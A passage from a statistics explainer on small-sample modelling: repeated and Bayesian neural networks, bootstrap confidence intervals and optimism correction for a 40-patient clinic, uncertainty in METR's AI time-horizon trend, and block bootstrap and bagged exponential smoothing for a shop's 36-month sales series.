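5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new starting weights and a new validation set, 20 to 30 times in all, and average the predictions.
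6. Move on to the next patient, until all 40 have a prediction.

With 25 repeats this takes 1,000 training runs. Shaikhina and Khovanova trained 2,000 similar networks in 280 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, so the clinic would need only a few minutes.

The best published evidence comes from an earlier version of the scheme, which Pasini and Langone used to predict precipitation in each of 49 years from three circulation indices. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values for their best networks and for linear regression with the same inputs.

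| Period | Network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.275 | 0.181 |
| Summer | 0.618 | 0.567 |
| Autumn | 0.531 | 0.530 |
| Winter | 0.302 | 0.070 |
| December to March | 0.537 | 0.469 |
| Whole year | 0.470 | 0.438 |

The networks' lead is mostly small, and three choices inflate it. In this version, the year left out for testing was also the validation set, so training stopped at the point that suited the test year, an advantage linear regression did not have. Pasini and Langone also picked the inputs using correlations from all 49 years, and reported the best of many networks. A correlation of 0.5 from 49 cases has a standard error of about 0.11, so the differences outside winter could easily be due to chance.

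The 2015 version fixes the stopping problem with a separate validation set. Pasini's claim that this can "definitely avoid any overfitting" is too strong. With only a few patients in the validation set, training can still stop at the wrong moment, and the result is still biased if the inputs were chosen using all the data. The article illustrates the scheme with a study of collapsed lungs but gives no accuracy figures.

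Leaving out one case at a time distorts the correlation for the same reason it distorts the AUC. A model that ignores its inputs and predicts the average of the other cases would get a correlation of exactly −1. The clinic should therefore keep Pasini's repeated networks but test them with stratified folds. The scheme does not suit the shop, because it would train on months that come after the one it predicts.

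### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over sets of weights, whereas ordinary training produces one set. The forecaster starts with a prior, for example that each weight is probably between −2 and 2, and gives each possible set of weights a probability that depends on the prior and on how well the set fits the data. The final forecast is the average of the forecasts from all sets, weighted by these probabilities. With the same prior, training with the penalty described above finds only the most probable set. Averaging matters most when many sets fit about equally well, which is typical with a few dozen cases.

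Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a network, so software estimates it from a sample of weight sets. The most accurate common method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves through the possible weights like a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys hold the probable ones. Each step uses the whole dataset, which takes too long with millions of cases but little time with 40. A thousand draws of 100 steps each take 100,000 passes over the data, about as much computation as 400 ordinary training runs of 250 passes.

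The evidence comes from datasets larger than the clinic's:

- *Bayesian deep neural networks for low-cost neurophysiological markers of Alzheimer's disease severity* (2018) used nested cross-validation on 188 patients. Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had significantly lower errors than standard networks and than a cheaper Bayesian approximation based on dropout. The published comparison does not include an ensemble.
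- *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) does compare with ensembles. On five regression datasets of hundreds to thousands of cases, the sampled networks were more accurate and gave better probabilities. The authors present the method as a research tool, not a practical one.
- *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) found a different kind of Bayesian network roughly level with an ensemble. Its typical error was 3.65 against 3.92 on Boston house prices, and 2.39 against 2.26 on cars' fuel consumption, and both gaps are smaller than the variation between trials.

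Ensembles are therefore a sensible substitute that takes less computation. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, explains that each member settles on one good set of weights, so the ensemble does not show how far the weights could vary around that set while still fitting the data. Combining ensembling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds little, according to *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), in which ten runs were not considerably better than one.

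The main difficulty with a very small dataset is choosing the prior. With 40 patients, the forecasts can depend heavily on it, so the clinic should repeat the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior. If the predicted risks change a lot, they come largely from the prior.

### The soil-mapping benchmark

The largest test of networks near this size is a 2025 benchmark by Barkov and colleagues on predicting soil properties from sensor readings. It uses 31 datasets, each from one field or farm, with 30 to 460 soil samples. Each dataset has three outcomes (organic matter or carbon, acidity and clay content), which makes 93 prediction tasks. Sixteen datasets have 3 to 17 inputs and a median of 52 samples. The other 15 contain spectra with 272 to 2,489 inputs and have a median of 98 samples. Barkov and colleagues reduced the spectra to between 2 and 32 principal components.

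Every method, including classical ones such as random forests and ridge regression, was tuned with 100 rounds of search inside nested five-fold cross-validation. The exception was the pretrained TabPFN, which needs no tuning. Each network design therefore took 2,500 tuning runs per task, plus 80 final runs, 16 for each outer fold.

On the low-dimensional data, the random forest was the best classical method. The plain multilayer network described so far, despite the tuning and the ensemble, did worse than the random forest, as did two newer designs, FT-Transformer and ModernNCA. TabPFN ranked first, beating the random forest on 36 of the 48 tasks. ExcelFormer, which combines inputs using the attention mechanism of language models, tied for second with TabM, which makes several predictions from one network using mostly shared weights. RealMLP, a plain network with many small improvements,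 also beat the random forest on most tasks.

On the spectra, ridge regression was the best classical method. TabPFN again had the best average rank but beat ridge on only 58% of the 45 tasks. RealMLP and two designs that predict from similar training cases each beat ridge on 62%, and the plain network lost again. Classical methods led in only one group, the spectral datasets with 50 samples or fewer.

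These win counts are weaker evidence than they look. The three outcomes in a dataset come from the same soil samples, so the 48 tasks are not independent. If every dataset went entirely one way, 36 to 12 would amount to 12 datasets to four, and coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. On the spectra, even 45 independent coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as 62% about one time in seven. The evidence against the plain network is stronger because it lost on both kinds of data.

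Soil data may also suit networks better than the clinic's table does. The inputs are all continuous sensor readings physically linked to the soil, and the outcomes are numbers, which carry more information per case than a yes or no. None of the datasets is a time series, so the benchmark is of very little use to the shop's owner. The 2026 follow-up reached similar conclusions with a newer version of TabPFN, but its 39 field-scale tasks come from the same collection. Its most striking result, a median error 14% below the best classical method on 44 of 46 tasks, comes from libraries of more than 14,000 samples.

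### Other tests below 100 cases

Benchmarks on datasets this small are rare. Barkov and colleagues list seven other recent benchmark studies, most with a median sample size in the thousands. *TabPack* (2026), a newer ensemble design, beat every other method except pretrained models at default settings on the TabArena benchmark, whose smallest dataset has 748 rows. Its developers caution that small validation sets may be a problem for it. Knauer and colleagues' benchmark goes down to 32 cases, but it includes networks trained from scratch only as part of AutoGluon, which mixes them with other models.

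The closest comparison comes from chemistry. In *Machine learning workflows beyond linear models in low-data regimes*, Dalmau, Sigman and Alegre-Requena (2025) tested networks, random forests and boosted trees (trees that each correct the previous ones) against linear regression on eight datasets of 18 to 44 reactions or molecules. With ordinary tuning, the non-linear models often overfitted. The researchers therefore tuned the models to minimise a new score. Half of it was the error in ordinary cross-validation, repeated ten times. For the other half, they sorted the cases by outcome, divided them into five parts, and took the larger of the errors on the lowest and highest parts. This second half penalises settings that fail outside the range of the training data.

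With this tuning, the network matched or beat linear regression on four of the eight datasets in cross-validation. But the tuning had minimised the same cross-validation error, which favours models with many settings over linear regression, which has few or none. On separate test sets, which avoid that bias, a non-linear method was best for five of the eight datasets. However, those test sets had only about four to nine cases each, and with three non-linear methods in the comparison, one of them was more likely to come out best by chance. Dalmau and colleagues also tested the network and the original linear model on new molecules for one dataset, and found typical errors of 5.31 and 5.32.

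## Bootstrapping independent observations

The clinic could see how far to trust its results if it recruited 40 new patients many times and repeated its analysis on each group, but it has only one group. In 1979 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed drawing the new groups from the data already collected, a method he called the bootstrap. The 40 patients stand in for the whole population, and the variation between simulated groups estimates how much a result would vary between real ones. The method assumes independent observations, so it suits the clinic's patients but not the shop's monthly data, which need block resampling (covered in the next section).

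### The procedure on the clinic table

Suppose the 40 patients have an average blood pressure of 140, with a standard deviation of 20. To get a 95% interval for the average in the population, the clinic

1. picks a patient at random, copies the whole row into a new table and puts the patient back, until the new table has 40 rows;
2. calculates the average blood pressure in the new table, called a resample;
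3. repeats this 10,000 times;
4. sorts the 10,000 averages and takes the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends of the interval.

This is the percentile interval, and here it runs from about 133.9 to 146.1. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages, about 3.1, is the bootstrap standard error. A resample leaves out any given patient with probability (39/40)⁴⁰, or 36%, so on average it contains about 25 of the 40 patients, some of them two or three times.

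Step 2 can compute any statistic, such as a median, a regression weight, or the difference between two models' AUCs on the same patients, and none of these needs its own formula. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) recommends 1,000 resamples for a rough answer and at least 10,000 when accuracy matters. Efron thought in 1993 that 200 were enough for a standard error, but computers were much slower then. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data were collected. If the clinic deliberately recruited 20 patients with a yes and 20 with a no, each resample should draw 20 rows from each group.

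### What resampling cannot add

The resampled averages centre on 140, the sample average, even if the population average is 134 and however many resamples are drawn. Hesterberg therefore warns against using the bootstrap to improve an estimate, since it is meant to show how accurate the original estimate is.

The bootstrap's accuracy also depends on the sample. If none of the 40 patients has diabetes, no resample contains a diabetic, and the interval doesn't account for how diabetics would differ. If the 40 patients happen to vary less than the population, the interval is too narrow. For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of 40 observations is typically off by about 11%, and that error carries over to the bootstrap standard error. Hesterberg suggests that for very small samples, assuming a particular distribution may be better than resampling.

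The bootstrap works badly or not at all for statistics that depend on only a few observations. It fails completely for the maximum, because no resample can contain a blood pressure above the highest of the 40, and 64% of resamples contain that highest value.

Regression models have a similar problem with rare categories. If three of the clinic's 40 patients smoke, 4% of resamples contain no smokers, so the effect of smoking can't be estimated, and 14% contain only one row from a smoker, so the estimate is close to arbitrary. For logistic regression, Hesterberg's alternative is to keep the 40 rows of predictors and draw each patient's outcome using the probability that the fitted model predicts. Every simulated dataset then includes all three smokers, but the method relies on the model. With five predictors and 40 patients, the fitted weights are probably too large, so the simulated outcomes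 would follow the predictors more closely than real ones do.

### Intervals that are too short

The percentile interval for an average is too short in small samples, for two reasons. Resampling reproduces the variance of the 40 values around their own mean, and this variance is (n−1)/n times the usual estimate of the population's variance. The percentile interval also extends roughly 1.96 standard errors each way, whereas an interval based on the t distribution, which allows for error in the standard error itself, extends 2.02 at n = 40 and 2.26 at n = 10. The table shows the two effects multiplied together, using Hesterberg's figures for data that follow a bell curve.

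| Observations | Factor from the variance | Factor from the t distribution | Interval too short by | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 18% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 9% | 93% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 4% | 94% |

The shortfall is minor for the whole clinic table, but if the clinic resamples the groups separately, it depends on the size of each group. In Hesterberg's example, a survey of welfare cheating by the UK's Department of Work and Pensions had only two people in each stratum, so bootstrapping within the strata would have made the standard error 29% too small.

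An easy repair is to use more extreme percentiles of the resampled averages as the ends of the interval. At n = 40, taking the 2.03rd and 97.97th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th makes the interval about as long as the t interval. At n = 10, the right percentiles are the 0.86th and 99.14th. Hesterberg calls this the expanded percentile interval.

Skewed data cause larger errors. Suppose the 40 patients stayed in hospital for 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 and a long tail of very long stays. The standard t interval runs from 6.8 to 13.2 days. Hesterberg's skewness-corrected formula shifts this to 7.6 to 14.0, because a sample of 40 can easily contain too few of the very long stays, which makes both the average and the standard error too low. The percentile interval, about 7.1 to 13.3, makes roughly a third of that correction.

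Hesterberg simulated exponential populations, which have a skew like this, and looked for the sample size at which each end of a 95% interval misses the true mean 2.25% to 2.75% of the time.

| Interval | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap-t | 101 |
| t with skewness correction | 220 |
| Expanded percentile | 2,235 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| Standard t | 4,815 |

No method meets this standard with 40 patients. The percentile interval is more accurate than the standard t interval only with about 35 or more observations, which contradicts the common belief that the bootstrap is the method to use for small samples.

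The bootstrap-t interval did best by a wide margin. For each resample, the clinic subtracts the original average from the resampled average and divides by the resample's standard error. It then uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios in place of the ±2.02 from a t table. If a statistic had no standard error formula, the clinic would have to bootstrap each resample again, which would take 51,000 calculations for 1,000 resamples with 50 second-level resamples each. The method also performs poorly for correlations, and it is awkward for an AUC because a resample in which the model ranks every patient correctly has an estimated standard error of zero.

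Efron's 1987 bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval shifts the percentiles using two numbers and needs no standard errors. The first number corrects for bias and comes from the share of resampled statistics that fall below the original one. The second corrects for a standard error that changes with the statistic, and comes from leaving out each patient in turn. For the hospital stays, about 52% of resampled averages would fall below the original, and the interval would run from the 4.5th to the 98.9th percentile. But BCa doesn't correct the shortness shown in the first table, so in a very small sample it can still cover the true value too rarely.

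### Bagging

Bagging, which averages the predictions of models fitted to several hundred resamples, is an exception to Hesterberg's warning against using the bootstrap to improve estimates.

A decision tree with one split might predict a 30% risk for patients under 60 and a 70% risk for older patients. A few different patients in the sample could have moved the split to 57 or 64. If the split falls below 61 in 70% of the resamples, the bagged risk for a 61-year-old is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. For a 75-year-old it stays at 70%. Averaging replaces one large step with many small ones, which is closer to how risk probably changes with age.

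Bagging has little effect on a stable model. The average of 10,000 resampled means is the sample mean plus a little random noise. Linear and ridge regression behave almost the same way, because the fits to the resamples scatter around the original fit and their average is close to it. Neural networks are less stable, like trees, because a slightly different sample can lead training to very different weights. Bagging can remove only part of this instability, because all the resamples come from the same patients.

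A drawback of bagging is that each model learns from only about 25 distinct patients. The clinic can use the 15 or so left out to decide when to stop training a network, or to test its predictions. Each patient is missing from about 36% of the resamples, so the clinic can average the predictions of the models that never saw that patient and compare the average with the patient's actual outcome. This gives the out-of-bag estimate, which is valid only if the clinic did not also use the left-out patients to decide when to stop training.

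A random forest modifies bagged trees by considering only a random subset of the predictors at each split, which makes the trees' errors less alike. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests still need far more than 40 patients.

### Testing a model without holding patients out

The bootstrap can also estimate how much a model's score on its own training data flatters it. The most widely used version, according to *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, is Harrell's optimism correction. For the clinic's ridge regression it works like this:

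1. Fit the model to all 40 patients and measure its AUC on them, say 0.85. This is the apparent AUC.
2. Draw a resample of 40 rows and repeat the entire procedure on it, including any choice of predictors or penalty.
3. Measure the new model's AUC on the resample and on the original 40 patients. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the apparent AUC.

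If the models average 0.88 on their own resamples and 0.80 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.08 and the corrected AUC is 0.77. The reasoning is that a resample relates to the 40 patients roughly as the 40 patients relate to the population. The correction applies to the final model, which is fitted to all 40 patients.

If the clinic chooses the penalty by cross-validation in step 2, it has to keep all copies of a patient in the same part. Otherwise the model will be tested on some patients it was trained on, and the chosen penalty will tend to be too weak.

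Harrell's method also fails for very flexible models, because the original 40 patients include the 25 the model was trained on. Suppose the predictors are pure noise and the model repeats the outcome of the most similar training patient. It gets 100% right on every resample. On the original patients, it gets those 25 right and about half of the other 15, for an accuracy of 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, which lowers the model's apparent accuracy from 100% to 82%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

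The .632 estimate uses the out-of-bag error instead. That error is somewhat pessimistic, because the models saw only 63.2% of the patients, so the method averages it with the apparent error, at weights of 0.632 and 0.368. For the noise example this gives an accuracy of 68%, still far too high. Efron and Robert Tibshirani's .632+ version, from 1997, puts more weight on the out-of-bag error the more the model overfits:

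R = (out-of-bag error − apparent error) / (no-information error − apparent error)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 R)

estimated error = (1−w) × apparent error + w × out-of-bag error

The no-information error is the error the model would have if predictors and outcomes were unrelated. In the noise example, the apparent error is 0 and the out-of-bag and no-information errors are both 50%, so R = 1, w = 1, and the estimate is the correct 50%. With a no-information AUC of 0.5, the clinic's out-of-bag AUC of 0.72 gives R = 0.37, w = 0.73, and an estimate of about 0.75.

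*Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) compared methods of estimating AUC on records from Down syndrome screening and Scottish pregnancies. Bootstrapping, repeated cross-validation and leaving out one pair at a time (one case with the outcome and one without) all gave unbiased AUCs with similar errors. Sample splitting, a single round of cross-validation and leave-one-out were biased, less accurate, or both.

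For the clinic, repeated cross-validation would therefore serve about as well as the bootstrap. Neither method reduces the noise from having only 40 patients.

### METR's trend in AI task length

METR, a research non-profit, publishes a widely cited AI forecasting chart that plots each AI system's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR runs each system about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

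METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, used 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 systems, 11 of which METR counts as state of the art. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest version in November, as a METR capability update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days, but gives no interval.

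METR computes its intervals with a three-level bootstrap that draws task families with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve (METR, 2026). The levels matter because attempts at the same task are far from independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. Resampling only the attempts would treat more than a thousand runs as independent and make the interval much too narrow.

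The resampling accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for the choice of AI systems, although the trend line is fitted to very few of them. METR's release lists new horizons for seven, from 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. A line fitted to these seven gives a doubling time of 138 days, with a 95% interval of 111 to 181 days from ordinary regression.

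Bootstrapping the seven points would not help. About 9% of resamples would contain neither version of GPT-4, leaving only systems released within nine months of each other. The other five systems alone give 118 days, with an interval from about 75 to 260. These intervals also assume that the systems scatter independently around the line, but developers build each system on the last and copy one another's methods, and all the systems attempt the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

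The early points strongly affect the trend, and they are uncertain. When METR changed its tasks, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's trend line counts them equally.

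The same METR note estimates that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35%, and that the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which lowered the fitted curve.

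Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in these times, which METR's intervals leave out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a practice that could change the doubling time.

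None of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and resampling cannot add longer ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The interval also depends on the trend METR fits. METR chose exponential growth because it fitted the systems released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, but the doubling time changes with the starting date. It is 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day estimate lies outside the interval for the 131-day estimate.

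Extrapolating METR's long-run trend from late 2025 would have badly underestimated growth over the next year. METR then estimated a doubling time of 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223, and a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Together, these imply a horizon of 15 to 23 hours in November 2026. Cotra, who allowed for some acceleration, guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. By Faisal's account, the November version put the best systems at about a full working week, measured partly on new and longer tasks. The bootstrap accounted for METR picking different tasks, but not for growth speeding up.

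## Bootstrapping a single time series

The clinic can draw its patients in any order, but the order of the shop's months carries information that a forecast needs. If the owner draws 36 months one at a time with replacement, the new series might open with a December, a June and another December. That series would have no regular Christmas peak and no link between one month and the next, so a model fitted to it would forecast values close to the overall mean.

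Shuffling also distorts estimates of uncertainty. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.6, the true standard error of the shop's average sales is about twice what shuffled resamples give. Putting the drawn months back in date order does not help. As Vinod and López-de-Lacalle (2009) point out in *Maximum Entropy Bootstrap for Time Series*, the result is nearly the original series, with some values repeated in place of others. With 36 months, each resample would leave out about 13.

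### Resampling blocks of months

The moving block bootstrap, which Künsch introduced in 1989, resamples runs of consecutive months. A series of n months contains n − l + 1 overlapping blocks of length l, so the shop's 36 months contain 33 blocks of four months. The owner draws nine of these blocks at random with replacement and joins them end to end to make a new 36-month series.

The correlation is preserved inside each block but broken where blocks join. With blocks of four, one in four pairs of neighbouring months falls across a join, so a lag-one correlation of 0.6 drops to about 0.45. Longer blocks break fewer pairs, but there are fewer of them and they overlap more, so the resamples become too similar. The table shows both effects for a 36-month series whose correlation is 0.6 at a lag of one month, 0.36 at two months and so on. The last column compares the bootstrap's typical standard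 error for average sales with the true one.

| Block length | Possible blocks | Lag-one correlation kept | Standard error, share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shuffling) | 36 | 0 | 49% |
| 4 | 33 | 0.45 | 71% |
| 6 | 31 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 12 | 25 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 18 | 19 | 0.57 | 53% |
| 24 | 13 | 0.58 | about 40% |

Even the best block length, around six months, gives a standard error a quarter too small, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average about 85% of the time at best. Blocks of 24 months do worse than shuffling, because any two of the 13 possible blocks share at least 12 months and their averages hardly differ. They also use the data unevenly, since months 13 to 24 appear in all 13 blocks and month 1 appears in only one.

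Software can choose the block length automatically. The notes for one package on Ecosyste.ms describe a method that estimates the bias and variance of the block bootstrap by resampling and picks the length that balances them. With only 36 months of data, those estimates would be very noisy, so it makes more sense to try a few lengths and see whether the answer changes.

Block methods improve as series get longer. In the simulations of *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* (2019), the coverage of 95% intervals approached 95% as the sample grew. Another method, which fits an autoregression (a model that predicts each value from earlier ones) and resamples its residuals, already had coverage close to 95% with 100 observations on one test model.

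Direct tests from 2025 or 2026 on series under 50 observations are hard to find. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) reports that the block bootstrap reaches nominal coverage only at larger effective sample sizes, because it has no small-sample correction. This agrees with the table, but the paper's series are much longer than the shop's, and one of its tests starts after 900 observations.

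The stationary bootstrap, which Politis and Romano proposed in 1994, varies the length of the blocks. After copying a month, the owner moves on to the following month with probability 5/6 and jumps to a randomly chosen month with probability 1/6, which gives blocks of six months on average. The owner treats month 1 as following month 36, so every month has the same chance of selection. With fixed-length blocks, the joins fall at regular intervals, so the correlation in a resample depends on the position within a block. Random lengths avoid this problem. The drawback is that, on average, one block in six contains a single month.

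Neither method suits raw sales that grow or vary by season. If sales rose from 100 to 275 units over the three years, a block from the third year followed by one from the first would create a drop that never happened. The stationary bootstrap would do the same whenever it wrapped from month 36 to month 1. Bergamelli, Novotný and Urga (2015), in *Maximum Non-Extensive Entropy Block Bootstrap for Non-stationary Processes*, note that these methods are designed for dependence that dies away over time.

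Blocks of six months also lose the link between one December and the next. Quilis's (2024) code, *Bootstrapping Time Series*, includes a seasonal bootstrap that keeps blocks aligned with the calendar. If the owner resampled whole calendar years, three years of sales would give only 27 possible series. It is more common to remove the trend and seasonal pattern first and resample what is left.

### Bagged exponential smoothing

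Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016), in *Bagging exponential smoothing methods using STL decomposition and Box–Cox transformation*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. For the shop, the steps are:

1. Transform the sales so that the seasonal swings and noise are about the same size at low and high sales.
2. Split the transformed series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.
3. Resample the remainder in blocks.
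4. Add the trend and season back and reverse the transformation, which gives a new 36-month sales history.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are, say, 99 new histories, and add the original.
6. Fit exponential smoothing to each of the 100, letting AICc choose the form of the model every time.
7. Average the 100 forecasts.

Step 1 uses the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces a sales figure y with

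(y^λ − 1)/λ, or ln y when λ = 0

A λ of 1 leaves the shape of the data unchanged. With λ = 0, December sales 50% above the average are 0.41 above it on the new scale, whether the shop averages 100 or 250 units a month. The software chooses λ from the data. Step 2 uses STL, which estimates the trend and seasonal pattern by repeated local regressions. If the data have no seasonal pattern, step 2 uses only a local regression.

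The method runs on 36 months of data, but it has little to resample. The default block for monthly data in *R/bootstrap.R*, Bergmeir and Petropoulos's code for the method, is 24 months, so a block can start at the 13 points in the shop's series shown in the table. Every resampled remainder then copies at least 18 consecutive months of the original remainder unchanged, though usually at different dates.

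The remainder also varies less than the true noise. The seasonal effect for each calendar month is estimated from three observations, which leaves the remainder with at most about two thirds of the noise variance, and the trend absorbs some more. All 100 histories share the same estimated trend and seasonal pattern. If a one-off order inflated one December, every history contains that inflation, and averaging the forecasts cannot remove it.

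A rolling-origin test that starts at month 24 would also test two different methods. The code treats monthly series of 24 months or fewer as non-seasonal and resamples them in blocks of eight months. From month 25 it uses the seasonal procedure, with only two possible starting points for each block. A shorter block, perhaps six months, gives more variety, since the season no longer depends on the blocks.

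### Results on yearly, quarterly and monthly series

The M3 competition's yearly series have a median of 19 observations for fitting, the quarterly series 44 and the monthly series 115. The table gives average symmetric percentage errors from Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez's 2014 conference talk of the same title, which used 30 histories per series. Theta, which won the competition, is roughly exponential smoothing plus half of the linear trend.

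| Method | Yearly (645 series) | Quarterly (756) | Monthly (1,428) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 18.66 | 9.84 | 14.38 |
| Bagged | 17.49 | 10.03 | 14.35 |
| Bagged, additive models on transformed data | 18.26 | 10.06 | 13.74 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 |
| Last value, adjusted for season | 17.88 | 9.95 | 16.89 |

On the monthly series, the additive version of bagging had the lowest percentage error of all 26 methods. About a quarter of its gain over ordinary exponential smoothing came from the transformation and the restriction to additive models, since those two changes alone gave an error of 14.22%. The talk concludes that the method was statistically significantly better than every competition entry, but the test it reports gives p = 0.087 against Theta and the commercial program ForecastPro.

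On the quarterly series, the bagged and ordinary versions did not differ significantly, and Theta was clearly better than all of them. On the yearly series, bagging was significantly better than exponential smoothing, but one version did worse than repeating the last value.

Even the yearly gain may be largely due to a weak benchmark. *Exploring the sources of uncertainty* (Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2018) repeated the comparison on the same yearly series, and bagging scored 17.03 against 17.11 for ordinary exponential smoothing. The benchmark probably improved mostly because the later software does not consider multiplicative trends, which can make forecasts grow out of control. Bagging kept its advantage on the monthly series, scoring 13.63 against 14.14.

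The shop's series has a monthly season, like the series on which bagging did well, but it is shorter than any of them, because the shortest monthly series in M3 has 48 observations.

### Why bagging helps

Exponential smoothing is a stable method with few parameters, so bagging should not reduce its variance much. Petropoulos and colleagues investigated why bagging still improves its forecasts, using 4,004 series from the M3 competition and the earlier M-competition, with 99 resampled histories for each.

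One of their examples, a monthly series of 126 observations, shows how much the choice of model depends on the noise. On the original data, the automatic procedure chose a model with additive seasonality and no trend. Of the 99 resampled series, it chose the same model for only 27 and a model with a trend for a third.

Petropoulos and colleagues then varied one thing at a time. They isolated the choice of model by taking the models the procedure selected on the resamples, refitting them to the original data, and weighting their forecasts by how often each was selected. They isolated the parameters by keeping the original model form and applying parameters estimated on the resamples to the original data. They isolated the data by keeping both the model and its parameters and changing only the history. The table shows average symmetric percentage errors over all 4,004 series.

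| Strategy | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| One automatically selected model | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Full bagging | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| Only the model varies | 13.65 | 13.99 |
| Only the parameters vary | 13.76 | 14.45 |
| Only the data vary | 13.95 | 14.48 |
| All models, weighted by an information criterion | 13.60 | – |

Letting only the model vary did slightly better than full bagging, so most of the benefit comes from combining different models. This fits the results of Cordeiro and Neves (2009), whose method kept the original model for every resampled series and often forecast no better than that model.

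For exponential smoothing, the best overall result came from a method without resampling. The forecaster fits every candidate model to the original data and weights each model's forecast in proportion to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between that model's information criterion and the lowest one. If the shop's three best models have AICc values of 200, 201 and 204, their weights are 57%, 35% and 8%. The method takes a few seconds and avoids the problem of 13 starting points, so it suits the owner better than bagging. It does not work for ARIMA, which has no finite list of models, but the bootstrap can supply the weights in that case.

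The gains are small, about 2% for exponential smoothing and 5% for ARIMA, and uneven. On the quarterly series, full bagging increased the error of exponential smoothing in both competitions, from 16.41 to 17.75 in the older one. Weighting models by how often they performed best on the resamples avoided that increase, with an error of 16.36.

Petropoulos and colleagues also checked whether bagging's advantage over a single model depends on the length of the series, and found no significant relationship within any data frequency. This is mildly encouraging for short series, but the check didn't include a shop with 36 months of data, and it doesn't show that the resamples are realistic. If the owner uses bagging, about 50 resamples should be enough, since the improvement tapers off after that.

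### Prediction intervals from simulated futures

The software for bagged forecasts also prints a lower and an upper limit. According to Bergmeir and Petropoulos's notes in *R/baggedModel.R*, these are the lowest and highest of the individual forecasts, not a prediction interval. Suppose the 100 forecasts for next December run from 480 to 520 units. The monthly noise in the shop's sales has a standard deviation of about 35 units, so even if the centre of the range is right, actual sales would fall inside it only 43% of the time.

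Simulation from a fitted model adds the missing noise. *3.5 Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, describes the procedure:

1. Fit a model to the 36 months and keep its residuals.
2. Forecast month 37 and add a residual drawn at random.
3. Treat the result as a real observation, forecast month 38, add another residual, and continue to month 48.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
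5. For each future month, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values as the 95% interval.

Bootstrapped intervals do not require normally distributed errors, and they can be asymmetric if the residuals are. *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models* explains that some exponential smoothing models have no formula for the interval, so simulation is the standard method for them. Bootstrapping assumes that future errors resemble past residuals. For ARIMA models, it also assumes that one-step errors are independent and identically distributed, according to the university textbook chapter *16 Uncertainty Quantification*.

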